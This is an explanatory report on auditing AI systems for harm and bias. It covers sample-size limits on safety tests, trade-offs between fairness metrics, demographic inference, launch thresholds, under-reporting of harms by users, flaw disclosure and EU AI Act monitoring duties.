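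If a chatbot produces no harmful answers in 3,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or 100,000 failures in 100 million outputs. The real number may be much lower, but the auditor can't tell from this test. To bring the upper limit down to 1,000 failures, the auditor would need 300,000 clean trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

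The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions provide much less information than 3,000 different questions. The medical guide adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse effects. Auditors should likewise ask how thoroughly the people or software grading a chatbot's answers looked for errors.

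A clean result can still be good evidence about common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a test separates a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result on 520 prompts, which makes that result strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce one, so a clean result is almost worthless for telling the two models apart.

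The definition of failure matters as much as the number of trials. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate, then repeats the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of failure. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Gemma produced almost none but had a non-refusal rate of 14.14%. A company that chose its definition after seeing these results could make either model look better.

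### When fairness measures conflict

Auditors also have to choose between fairness measures, because a system often can't satisfy all of them. The measures conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the outcome the system predicts. The table uses invented figures for a score that flags defendants as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
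| Reoffend, flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 400 | 640 |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **Share flagged** | 50% | 30% |
| **Predictive value** (share of flagged people who reoffend) | 80% | 80% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 8.6% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders. But people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a false flag. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. The quantities obey an identity,

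FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR),

where p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ. The only exceptions are perfect predictions and equal base rates. As *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, a system can equalise predictive value and false negative rates, but the cost in unequal false positives may be large when base rates are far apart.

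The same arithmetic explains how both sides' claims could be true in the dispute over a reoffending score. ProPublica criticised the score because its false positive rates differed between two groups. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both.

Equal selection rates conflict with the other measures too. Flagging half of group B would mean flagging at least 200 people who would not reoffend. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends checking base rates before relying on selection rates.

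A company can sometimes equalise one measure across groups by giving each group its own cut-off. It may then treat people with the same score differently, and in the US the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

The choice of measure should depend on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because a missed case gets no further attention. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it suggests calibration, so that a score means the same thing for every patient.

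Base rates can themselves be wrong. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where police patrol, just as medical costs partly reflected who could get care. An auditor should therefore record how the company measured the outcome as well as which fairness measure it chose. An entry for the invented score might read:

> We will keep the groups' false positive rates within 3 points of each other, because a false flag can keep someone in jail. We accept that the score will miss more reoffenders in group A. We measure reoffending by new arrests, which may overstate the difference between the groups. The legal director approved this on 4 May, before testing.

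The entry names the person who made the choice and the people it disadvantages, and its date shows that the choice came before the results.

### Testing without data on race or other traits

All these comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to, and many companies don't have that information. US lenders, for example, generally aren't allowed to collect applicants' race except for mortgages. Auditors who lack this data have three main options.

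The simplest way to get demographic data is to ask people to volunteer it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey. Those who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but could not reliably estimate its size. Volunteered data also create a privacy risk, since a leak would expose what people said about themselves.

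The auditor can instead infer race from other data. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and a White American is three times as likely as a Black American to live in a particular district. If someone with that surname lives there, the probability that they are Black falls from 60% to about 33%, or 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 3).

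Mistakes in these labels affect the measured gap. If a system's true error rate is 10% for Black users and 5% for White users, but a fifth of those labelled Black are White and a twentieth of those labelled White are Black, the measured rates will be 9% and 5.25%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.75. This assumes that mislabelled people have the same error rates as the rest of their group, which may not be true. BISG is more likely to label someone Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and such areas may differ in income as well as race.

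*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred with self-reported race in North Carolina voter records linked to car insurance prices. It found that inferred race could make disparities look smaller or larger, even when most of the labels were correct. Earlier studies of mortgages also found errors in both directions. Auditors who use inferred race should therefore check it against volunteered data where they can, and report a range of possible gaps.

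Inferring demographics raises its own privacy problem, because the company creates sensitive guesses about people who never agreed to them. LinkedIn's system tries to limit this. It uses probabilities and never assigns a member to a single race. The responsible AI team holds the demographic estimates, the product team holds the outcomes, and encryption lets them calculate group averages without seeing each other's data. The software also randomly changes some survey answers before the analysis, so nobody can be certain what any one person said. The system deletes the individual estimates afterwards. This protection makes the measurements less precise, so the audit needs more people to detect a gap.

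Counterfactual tests that swap names are the best option for privacy because the auditor can invent the applicants. They also avoid mislabelling users. But they can't measure how large a gap real users experience, and they would have been useless at pymetrics, whose models scored applicants on how they played games and didn't use their names. A company with enough resources should use these tests alongside volunteered or inferred demographic data.

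### Setting limits before launch

*Algorithm Audits* (2025), slides from the California Assembly's website, divides preparation for an audit into identifying harms, defining metrics and setting targets. Targets may be absolute, such as an error rate under 10%, or relative, such as a gap no larger than the one under the existing process. The slides distinguish warnings from red lines that require someone to intervene. Their example is a legal settlement over housing adverts on Meta's platforms, which set targets for how closely the audience that saw an advert matched the audience eligible to see it. The targets tightened over time, and an independent monitor checked them.

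A limit is easier to apply if the auditor reports an interval. For a gap between two error rates, the approximate 95% interval is

(e₂ − e₁) ± 1.96 × √[e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂].

If two groups have error rates of 5% and 8%, with 1,200 cases per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 5 points. If the largest difference allowed is 2 points, the company can't tell whether the system meets that limit. A simple rule is to pass a system only when the whole interval is below the limit, fail it when the whole interval is above, and otherwise collect more data. Someone should decide in advance who pays for the extra data and whether the launch waits for it.

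Pass-fail verdicts are less reliable when the result is near the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit, 6 changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. This contrast is only suggestive, because the paper made the comparison after the fact and many of the verdicts used the same records. Verdicts from the reversed test, which checks whether groups are close enough to count as equivalent, changed whether or not the interval contained the limit. Auditors who use that test should therefore fix the settings in advance and rerun close results.

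No set of metrics covers every problem. OpenAI's testers, for example, noticed something odd about GPT-4o that its metrics had missed. A company could give such warnings weight by letting any expert tester file a written objection with at least one example. The company would then delay the release until someone outside the product team had investigated. The investigator could confirm a fix, show with a new test that the problem is rare and minor, or refer the objection to a named executive, who would have to sign any decision to launch anyway. A deadline of perhaps five working days would stop a vague objection from holding up a product indefinitely.

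### A sample scorecard

Rentwise, a fictional chatbot, answers tenants' questions about housing law. About 10% of its users write in a second language, which auditors can usually tell from the text. The company ran a pilot of 200,000 conversations and expects 2 million a year after launch. It set the limits first, then tested the chatbot on 1,200 ordinary questions and 600 harmless but sensitive ones from each language group. Both columns of results below describe the same data.

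| Subject | Favourable dashboard | Self-critical scorecard (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 94.7% of answers are correct | Worst group, second-language users: 8% wrong (6.6–9.7%) | Under 10% in each group | Pass |
| Gap in wrong answers | Accuracy is above 90% in both groups | 3 points (1–5) | Under 2 points | Undecided |
| Harmful answers | Filter blocked 340 harmful answers | Filter missed 60 of 400, or 15% (12–19%) | Under 10% | Fail |
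| Refusals | Only 3.6% of harmless sensitive questions refused | 9% for second-language users, 3% for others; gap of 6 points (3.3–8.7) | Gap under 2 points | Fail |
| Appeals | Only 50 appeals in the whole pilot | 30 of 50 upheld, or 60% (46–72%) | Under 20% | Fail |
| Coverage | Tests cover 36 topics | 140 of 1,000 sampled questions, or 14%, match no topic (12–16%) | Under 10% | Fail |
| Advice to ignore a court date | No cases in 3,000 tests | Up to 0.1%, or 2,000 cases a year | Under 0.01% | Undecided |
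| Expert testers | Six of eight recommend launch | Two found that answers about eviction omit the deadline to respond | No open objections | Hold |

Every figure on the dashboard is accurate, but the company's own limits don't allow it to release Rentwise yet. The eviction answers are the most urgent problem, because a tenant who misses the deadline may lose their home. To pass, the court-date row would need about 30,000 tests without an error. If the true gap in wrong answers is 3 points, the company would need about 9,500 cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds 2 points. It would probably do better to spend the money for those tests on improving the answers that second-language users get.

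## Why users leave harmful outputs unreported, and how to get more reports

Rentwise received only 50 appeals from the 200,000 conversations in its pilot, although tests found that 8% of its answers to second-language users were wrong. The low number of appeals doesn't show that the errors did little harm, because the person harmed may not be the one who used Rentwise. Suppose a tenant facing eviction writes to a housing charity, where an adviser types her question into Rentwise and emails her the answer, which leaves out the deadline for responding to the court. She misses the deadline and loses her home.

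Rentwise's developers will hear about this only if she gets past six obstacles. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 people harmed in similar ways.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Know that an AI was involved | 70% | 700 |
| Notice the error | 40% | 280 |
| See it as wrong, and not as bad luck or their own mistake | 70% | 196 |
| Find a way to report it | 50% | 98 |
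| Think a report is worth the trouble | 20% | 20 |
| Make themselves understood to whoever reads it | 50% | 10 |

The reporting rate here is 2%, and the company can use half of the reports. If everyone who reached the fourth step found a way to report, the number of reports would double. But 720 of the 1,000 people had already dropped out because they didn't know about the AI or didn't notice the error, and a better form would not lead them to report.

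### Hidden systems and unnoticed errors

The tenant stops at the first step because the adviser signed the email. She is not a user of Rentwise, and many other people affected by AI decisions are not users either. Employers use hiring tools to assess applicants, and the patients whom hospitals ranked by predicted cost never saw their scores. People can even be unaware of a system they use every day. Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a 2015 paper and found that 25 did not know an algorithm chose which posts they saw, and that some had blamed their friends when posts went missing.

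The tenant might have missed the error even if she had used Rentwise herself. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so it is hard for them to check the answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Omissions are even harder to spot, because everything in the answer may be true. The study of Claude's ratings also found that some users approve of harmful answers.

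### One person sees one result

People can detect unequal treatment only by comparing their results with those of others. The hypothetical hiring tool in the first section has false negative rates of 10% for one group and 30% for the other. By the previous section's sample-size formula, about 59 qualified people from each group would have to find one another and pool their results to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

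*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Kingsley, 2023) summarises research on four cases in which users investigated an algorithm together. In one, Apple Card applicants could not test the algorithm directly, but spouses could compare their credit limits. After a famous person's tweet drew attention to the issue, users asked whether Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, was giving women less credit. New York State's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and announced in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The couples had good reason to ask, but spouses' limits can differ for many reasons, and only the bank's records could settle the question.

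Users of Portrait AI, an app that turned selfies into 19th-century portraits, had easier access, but most raised no concerns. A few said on Twitter that the app changed people's race. Kingsley suggests that the rest may have been unaware of any bias because no celebrity or news outlet had pointed it out.

How a product displays its results also affects what people notice. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to look for bias in Google Images, which shows a grid of pictures. One participant did not comment that the weddings looked very Western until they spotted one from a different culture. When a chatbot returns a single picture, users have no others alongside it for comparison.

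### Who sees a result as harmful

Ordinary users sometimes find problems that experts have missed, which Shen and colleagues called "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. Experts may lack the cultural knowledge to know where to look, or a problem may appear only in real use. In one case, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, so they tested it with their own pictures and built on each other's results. But we know about such cases because users found the problem, so we can't tell from them how many harms users miss.

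DeVos and colleagues studied how users search for harmful outputs. After a session with Google Images, participants kept a diary of possible algorithmic harms for two weeks and were paid $5 per report, up to $30. Twenty-two people sent 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Participants' own experiences shaped what they found. For example, one who identified as plus-size noticed that the results for "group of people" lacked larger bodies.

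Even these paid volunteers were often unsure. Ten said they had trouble telling whether a bias was really there, and only 77 of the 160 reports described the issue as both algorithmic and harmful. Some participants took the search results as evidence about the world, which leaves a user with nothing to report. One saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that it must be "a predominantly women's field".

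*Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) measured such differences in a survey of 2,179 people in the US. Each participant rated the harmfulness of four sets of image-search results. Earlier research had identified three of the sets as biased, and the fourth showed trees or flowers. The table gives the share who rated each biased set as somewhat, very or totally harmful, with the figure for people from marginalised groups first and the figure for everyone else second.

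| Results shown | By gender | By sexual orientation | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors or professors, all men | 69.1% / 45.2% | 67.1% / 56.5% | 54.9% / 61.6% |
| Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | 41.6% / 23.5% | 47.2% / 27.7% | 27.6% / 35.2% |
| Babies or chief executives, all white | 74.5% / 56.0% | 75.9% / 61.6% | 62.9% / 66.2% |

The differences by gender and sexual orientation remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. For gender, the marginalised group had 1.56 to 1.89 times the odds of giving a more severe rating. But people from marginalised races were no more likely than others to object to the all-white results, and Kingsley and colleagues could only speculate about why.

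People who had experienced more everyday discrimination gave higher harm ratings, but familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference. Technical staff may therefore have no advantage in recognising this kind of harm. The paper also recommends recruiting people who understand societal bias, but its estimates offer little support for this, because in all three cases the estimated effect was larger for people who called themselves "not very aware" of such bias than for those who said they were "very aware".

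The researchers also read a sample of 108 explanations from people who saw no harm. In 47 of them, the participant judged the results in purely technical terms, such as by saying that the search engine had returned results that matched the query. The researchers showed participants each pattern and asked them to rate it, so the survey can't show how many would have noticed the pattern themselves or reported it. The responses do suggest that the number of complaints about an output will depend partly on who sees it.

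### Finding a channel and thinking it worthwhile

People who recognise a harm may not know where to report it. One participant in the study by DeVos and colleagues asked, "Who do I write to, to make this complaint?" Another would not go looking for someone to tell. A third had reported harmful things on Facebook and Instagram and found that "it still doesn't go anywhere", which gives people a good reason not to report again.

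The reporting form can be an obstacle. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that platforms base their report categories on their own policies, so people have to misdescribe what happened to report it. In September 2023, he could not find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

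His earlier team at Facebook had learned that well over 90% of the issues people reported did not break the company's rules, so a reviewer who checked only for violations would have dismissed nearly all of them. In half of the experiences that teenagers called most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. A chatbot's reporting form could miss problems in the same way if it offered "hateful", "violent" and "illegal" but had no category for an answer that omits a deadline.

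Chatbot users can often click a thumbs-down button, which takes less effort than a written complaint but explains less. Providers seldom publish the share of answers that receive a click. Users may also object in the conversation. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports explicit feedback in as many as 30% of a hand-labelled sample of chats. An auditor who looks only at button clicks would miss these comments.

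### The gap at Instagram

Meta measured users' bad experiences directly in the summer of 2021, with a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. It asked a random sample of Instagram users about five issues each, drawn at random from a list of 22, according to slides later filed in court (Meta, 2024). The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the sample at almost 240,000. Of those who responded, 51.6% had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about in the previous week.

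In October 2021, Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to compare survey results with the company's reporting data. He wrote that 51% of users had a bad experience each week, 1% of those users reported it, and 2% of those who reported it got the content removed. At those rates, out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience in a given week, 51 would report it and about one would get the content removed.

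The 22 issues included seeing too many adverts, the app crashing and too few people seeing one's posts. A crash involves no offending post to report, so the 1% probably understates how often people report serious harm. The share of people who had experienced any of the 22 issues must have been higher than 51.6%, because the survey asked each person about only five. The survey team also revised some results substantially, lowering its estimate of the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week from 24.4% to 13%.

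Most people did something other than report. The most common response was to block or mute the account, and the next was to close Instagram. Either response may solve the user's immediate problem without the company learning what went wrong.

Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records Senator Richard Blumenthal contrasting Meta's statement that bullying and harassment made up 0.08% of content with its survey finding that 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds faced bullying on Instagram every week. Both numbers could be right, because the survey counts people and the published metric, described in Meta's *Prevalence*, counts views. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week and each has a 0.08% chance of breaking the bullying rules, the chance of seeing at least one such post that week is 1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%.

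The prevalence metric also leaves out private messages and content that upsets someone without breaking a rule. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened in a private message. Prevalence can therefore fall without any improvement in some of the experiences that teenagers described.

Meta has defended such surveys, saying they led it to create features such as warnings on hurtful comments (Ortutay, 2023, *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress*). But Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a court deposition (Rozen, 2026, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*). A company spokesman added that the figure on nude images came from users' survey answers, not a review of posts. The halving of the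 estimate for sexual advances supports some of Mosseri's caution. However, most of those advances arrived in private messages, so a review of posts would not have found them.

An auditor should not apply the 1% figure to a chatbot, because users could report wrong answers even less often. A teenager who receives an insult usually knows it at once, whereas a chatbot user may never discover that an answer was wrong. The survey's method transfers better, since a provider can ask a random sample of users about specific recent experiences, such as whether they later learned that an answer was wrong. The provider should also ask affected people who are not users, though it will often need the deployer's help to reach them.

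### Drug side effects

Medicine has studied under-reporting for much longer. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies looked intensively for side effects in particular groups of patients, then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. A median of 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

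Even serious side effects usually went unreported. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, it was 95% for serious side effects. In studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, it was 85%.

The 94% figure doesn't carry over to AI. Most of these reports depended on doctors, who have medical training but little time, and a drug report takes much longer than a click. People may also not know that an AI was involved, whereas patients usually know which drugs they have taken. The finding about severity is more useful to an auditor because it undermines the assumption that users will report the worst errors. AI companies also have an advantage over drug regulators because they often keep logs of their systems' outputs. Reviewers can check a random sample of these for errors, much as these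 studies looked for side effects.

### When reports arrive but nobody can use them

Company staff still have to be able to interpret the reports they receive. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Guo and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies who had involved users in testing their AI products. All 12 described difficulty combining and interpreting what users told them.

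In ordinary data labelling, a company asks several people the same question and uses the majority answer. One practitioner said this fails for harm because the only person who finds a sentence offensive, "auditor number 39" in their example, may be the only one from the group it insults. But someone has to read every lone objection to take them all seriously, and another practitioner did not know how to find the most valuable reports among thousands.

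Managers also wanted numbers. When one practitioner could not say what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad and offered "a complex story" instead, a product manager called this distracting and counterproductive. Volunteers' reports can't supply that percentage, because volunteers are not a random sample of users, but the reports can show a company what to look for.

A company's response can depend more on who reports a problem than on what the problem is. Eight of the 12 practitioners said that companies prioritised some users over others. One expected the business team to put a concern from a large group of researchers at a major institute ahead of the same concern from a single community college user, and said it was all about "yelling power". Companies also feared publicity. One team had invited users to find faults, and some of them turned the worst outputs into a story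 for social media instead of reporting them.

Even a company that reads its complaints can be slow to find their cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first the company could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

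The first of three bugs, a routing error, began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August made the error much more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests. The other two bugs began in late August, and one of them sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change.

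The postmortem gives several reasons for the delay. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Internal evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

The early complaints were hard to detect because they barely raised the total. Suppose a misrouted request is three times as likely as a normal one to produce a complaint. Total complaints then rise by only 1.6% when 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, but by 32% when 16% do. If the company had recorded the server type with each complaint, it could have compared complaint rates between servers and looked for the threefold difference from the start. Companies should therefore attach the model version, platform, server type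 and time to every report automatically, because users can't supply most of this themselves.

### Better report forms

Changing a form can greatly increase how many people complete it. When Bejar and his team at Facebook began redesigning their tools for reporting bullying, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions. By the end, 82% did, even though the new version had more steps. The new version, which the team worded with teenagers' help, asked what was happening, what the teenager felt and how strongly, then offered help that suited the answers.

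The comparison covers only people who had already opened the form, not those who never noticed a problem or never found the form. The later version also dealt with a wider range of problems, and Bejar's testimony doesn't mention a control group. Even so, a change this large makes it hard to argue that teenagers abandon forms simply because they are too long.

Rentwise might put a form beside each answer, with choices such as "This turned out to be wrong", "It left out something important" and "It treated me differently". The system would attach the conversation if the user agreed. The adviser's email should say that an AI helped write the answer and include a link that lets the tenant report a problem without an account. Because people may discover an error weeks later, the link has to keep working after the conversation ends.

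The company should also reply to people who file reports. Bejar found that the best measure of a reporting tool was whether people said they got the help they needed. The company could ask users this after closing each report and publish the results by language group. It should expect more reports after it introduces a better form, and it should avoid rewarding managers for keeping the number low.

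### Bounties and recruited users

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find unfair behaviour, much as software companies pay for security flaws. Twitter held the first such contest in 2021, offering a top prize of $3,500 for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and showed that the algorithm favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entry showed that it tended to favour Latin script over Arabic. Both entries revealed biases that the users' original complaint, which was about race, had not included.

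Twitter had already begun to phase out the algorithm, so the contest shows little about how a company would respond to flaws in a product it wanted to keep. Bounties also suit people with technical skills and spare time. Like red teaming, they give little evidence of how common a problem is.

Recruited panels can reach people who would never enter a contest. One practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues worked on a model that predicted who might donate to an institution. After talking to donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its data favoured privileged groups, and changed how it defined the problem. Another team paid online workers to flag offensive sentences, and the workers found many that the team's model had missed.

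Recruitment was a problem for all 12 practitioners. Six relied heavily on personal networks or existing contacts, so they had trouble reaching communities that nobody on the team knew. A US company with few Asian employees, for example, struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge labels for a disputed sea area. Another difficulty was payment. One team discussed paying users for good feedback but dropped the idea because it could not define "good".

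Without instructions, users may misunderstand the task or leave out details that engineers need. But a specific question, such as whether an output is biased against women, directs their attention to what the team already suspects. A panel could first explore freely and then work through a checklist, with the two sets of findings kept separate.

Panels also burden the people AI systems are most likely to harm, who have to look at offensive material repeatedly. Kingsley and colleagues suggest recruiting "allies" to share the work, such as people with friends or relatives in marginalised groups. Their survey found that people with such ties to marginalised genders or sexual orientations gave higher harm ratings. Allies should supplement panel members from the affected groups, not replace them, because giving high ratings in a survey doesn't show that allies would notice the same problems as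 those members.

### Shared tools and personalised systems

*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) describes WeAudit, a system from university researchers, as a way for users to audit generative AI with other members of their community and report harms in a form that practitioners can act on. Its designers tested it in a three-week study with users and interviewed people who work on generative AI in industry. They found that it helped users notice and explain possible harms, two steps at which many reports fail. It would be harder to show that companies then fix more problems.

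Cha argued in August 2026 that many audits are poorly suited to chatbots that adapt to each user. Auditors often test a version with no memory, compare broad demographic groups and treat the definition of harm as fixed. A personalised chatbot may behave differently after months of conversation. Two people from the same group may also react differently to the same answer, and one person's view can change. Someone might at first enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture, then later find them stereotyped.

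Cha therefore proposes auditing users' interactions with the chatbot, with ways for users to describe a harm, challenge the system's assumptions about them and change how it adapts. Cha argues that having the chatbot learn each user's preferences instead would require the most work, and the most disclosure of private information, from users in minority groups, whom the system is more likely to misjudge.

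The position paper doesn't test its proposals. It also deliberately excludes slurs and other content that nearly everyone considers harmful, which auditors can still look for with ordinary tests. Auditors can't detect unequal treatment from individual reports, which is a larger problem. If a chatbot gives men better salary advice, each user may still be satisfied with their own advice. Auditors of personalised systems therefore need both users' reports and comparisons between groups, including tests on simulated users with long conversation histories.

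### Sharing flaws between companies

When someone outside a company finds a flaw in its AI system, other providers' systems may have the same one. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions to handle such flaws more like security bugs. At present, people tend to email a developer privately, with no way to know what happens next, or post the flaw on social media, and neither route ensures that it gets fixed.

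The proposal has three parts. A standard report form would help developers reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Legal protection would stop companies from suing or banning people who test their products in good faith. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would pass reports to every developer whose system might have the same flaw and track how each one responded. In April 2025 the researchers were building a prototype website and discussing a pilot of the centre.

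Security reporting is an encouraging precedent, since software companies once resisted it too. But anyone who follows the same steps can usually reproduce a security flaw, whereas a bias may appear only across hundreds of outputs. The form would therefore need room for a set of test cases and a comparison between groups. It would suit researchers and organised user groups better than the evicted tenant, who first needs someone to correct her case.

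### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to monitor them after release rather than wait for complaints. Providers must have a documented monitoring plan, and must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents.

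Article 73 then requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report must be made no later than the deadlines below, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
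| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can therefore be a serious incident. But the deadline starts only when someone becomes aware of it, and a single applicant is unlikely to recognise the pattern. The duty's effect will depend on whether the monitoring plan compares groups.

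The Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make certain decisions about them, which addresses the first step in the table at the start of this section. A person can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them (Article 86), and anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85). Providers must have procedures for communicating with customers and other interested parties, but the Act does not specifically require them to run a public complaints form.

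Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents under a separate duty.

A chatbot like Rentwise would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because it gives tenants general advice and doesn't decide their cases. Its provider would still have to make sure people who talk to it know it is an AI. The charity's adviser would therefore know, but the rule would not require anyone to tell the tenant who received the answer by email.

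## Estimating the harm that nobody reported

If every harmed user were equally likely to report, an auditor could use complaints to compare groups even though most of them stay silent. But some groups report harm less often than others, and this can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 belong to group A.

| | Users | People harmed | Reports | Share of users | Share of reports |
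|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 40 (1% of those harmed) | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 18,000 (2%) | 360 (2% of those harmed) | 90% | 90% |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 22,000 (2.2%) | 400 (1.8% of those harmed) | 100% | 100% |

The chatbot harms members of group A twice as often as other users, but they are half as likely to report the harm. The company therefore receives four reports per 10,000 users in each group and sees no gap.

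### When a group sends too many reports

Complaints are more informative to an auditor when one group sends a disproportionate number of them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users. A group that makes up 10% of users but sends 17.5% of reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The system may be harming that group more often, or its members may be more likely to report harm.

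To separate these explanations, the paper defines a report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. The reports include mistaken ones. In the table, ρ is 1.8% for all users and 1% for group A. Over-representation is then the product of two factors:

share of reports ÷ share of users = (ρ_G ÷ ρ) × RR_G,

where ρ_G is the ratio for group G, and RR_G is its relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the rate for all users. Suppose the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and the auditor is willing to assume that ρ_G is no more than b times ρ. Dividing by b gives

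RR_G ≥ β ÷ b.

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning the group experiences harm at least 40% more often than the average user. The conclusion depends on b, which the auditor can't learn from the reports. If b could be as high as 1.75, the same reports would be compatible with no disparity.

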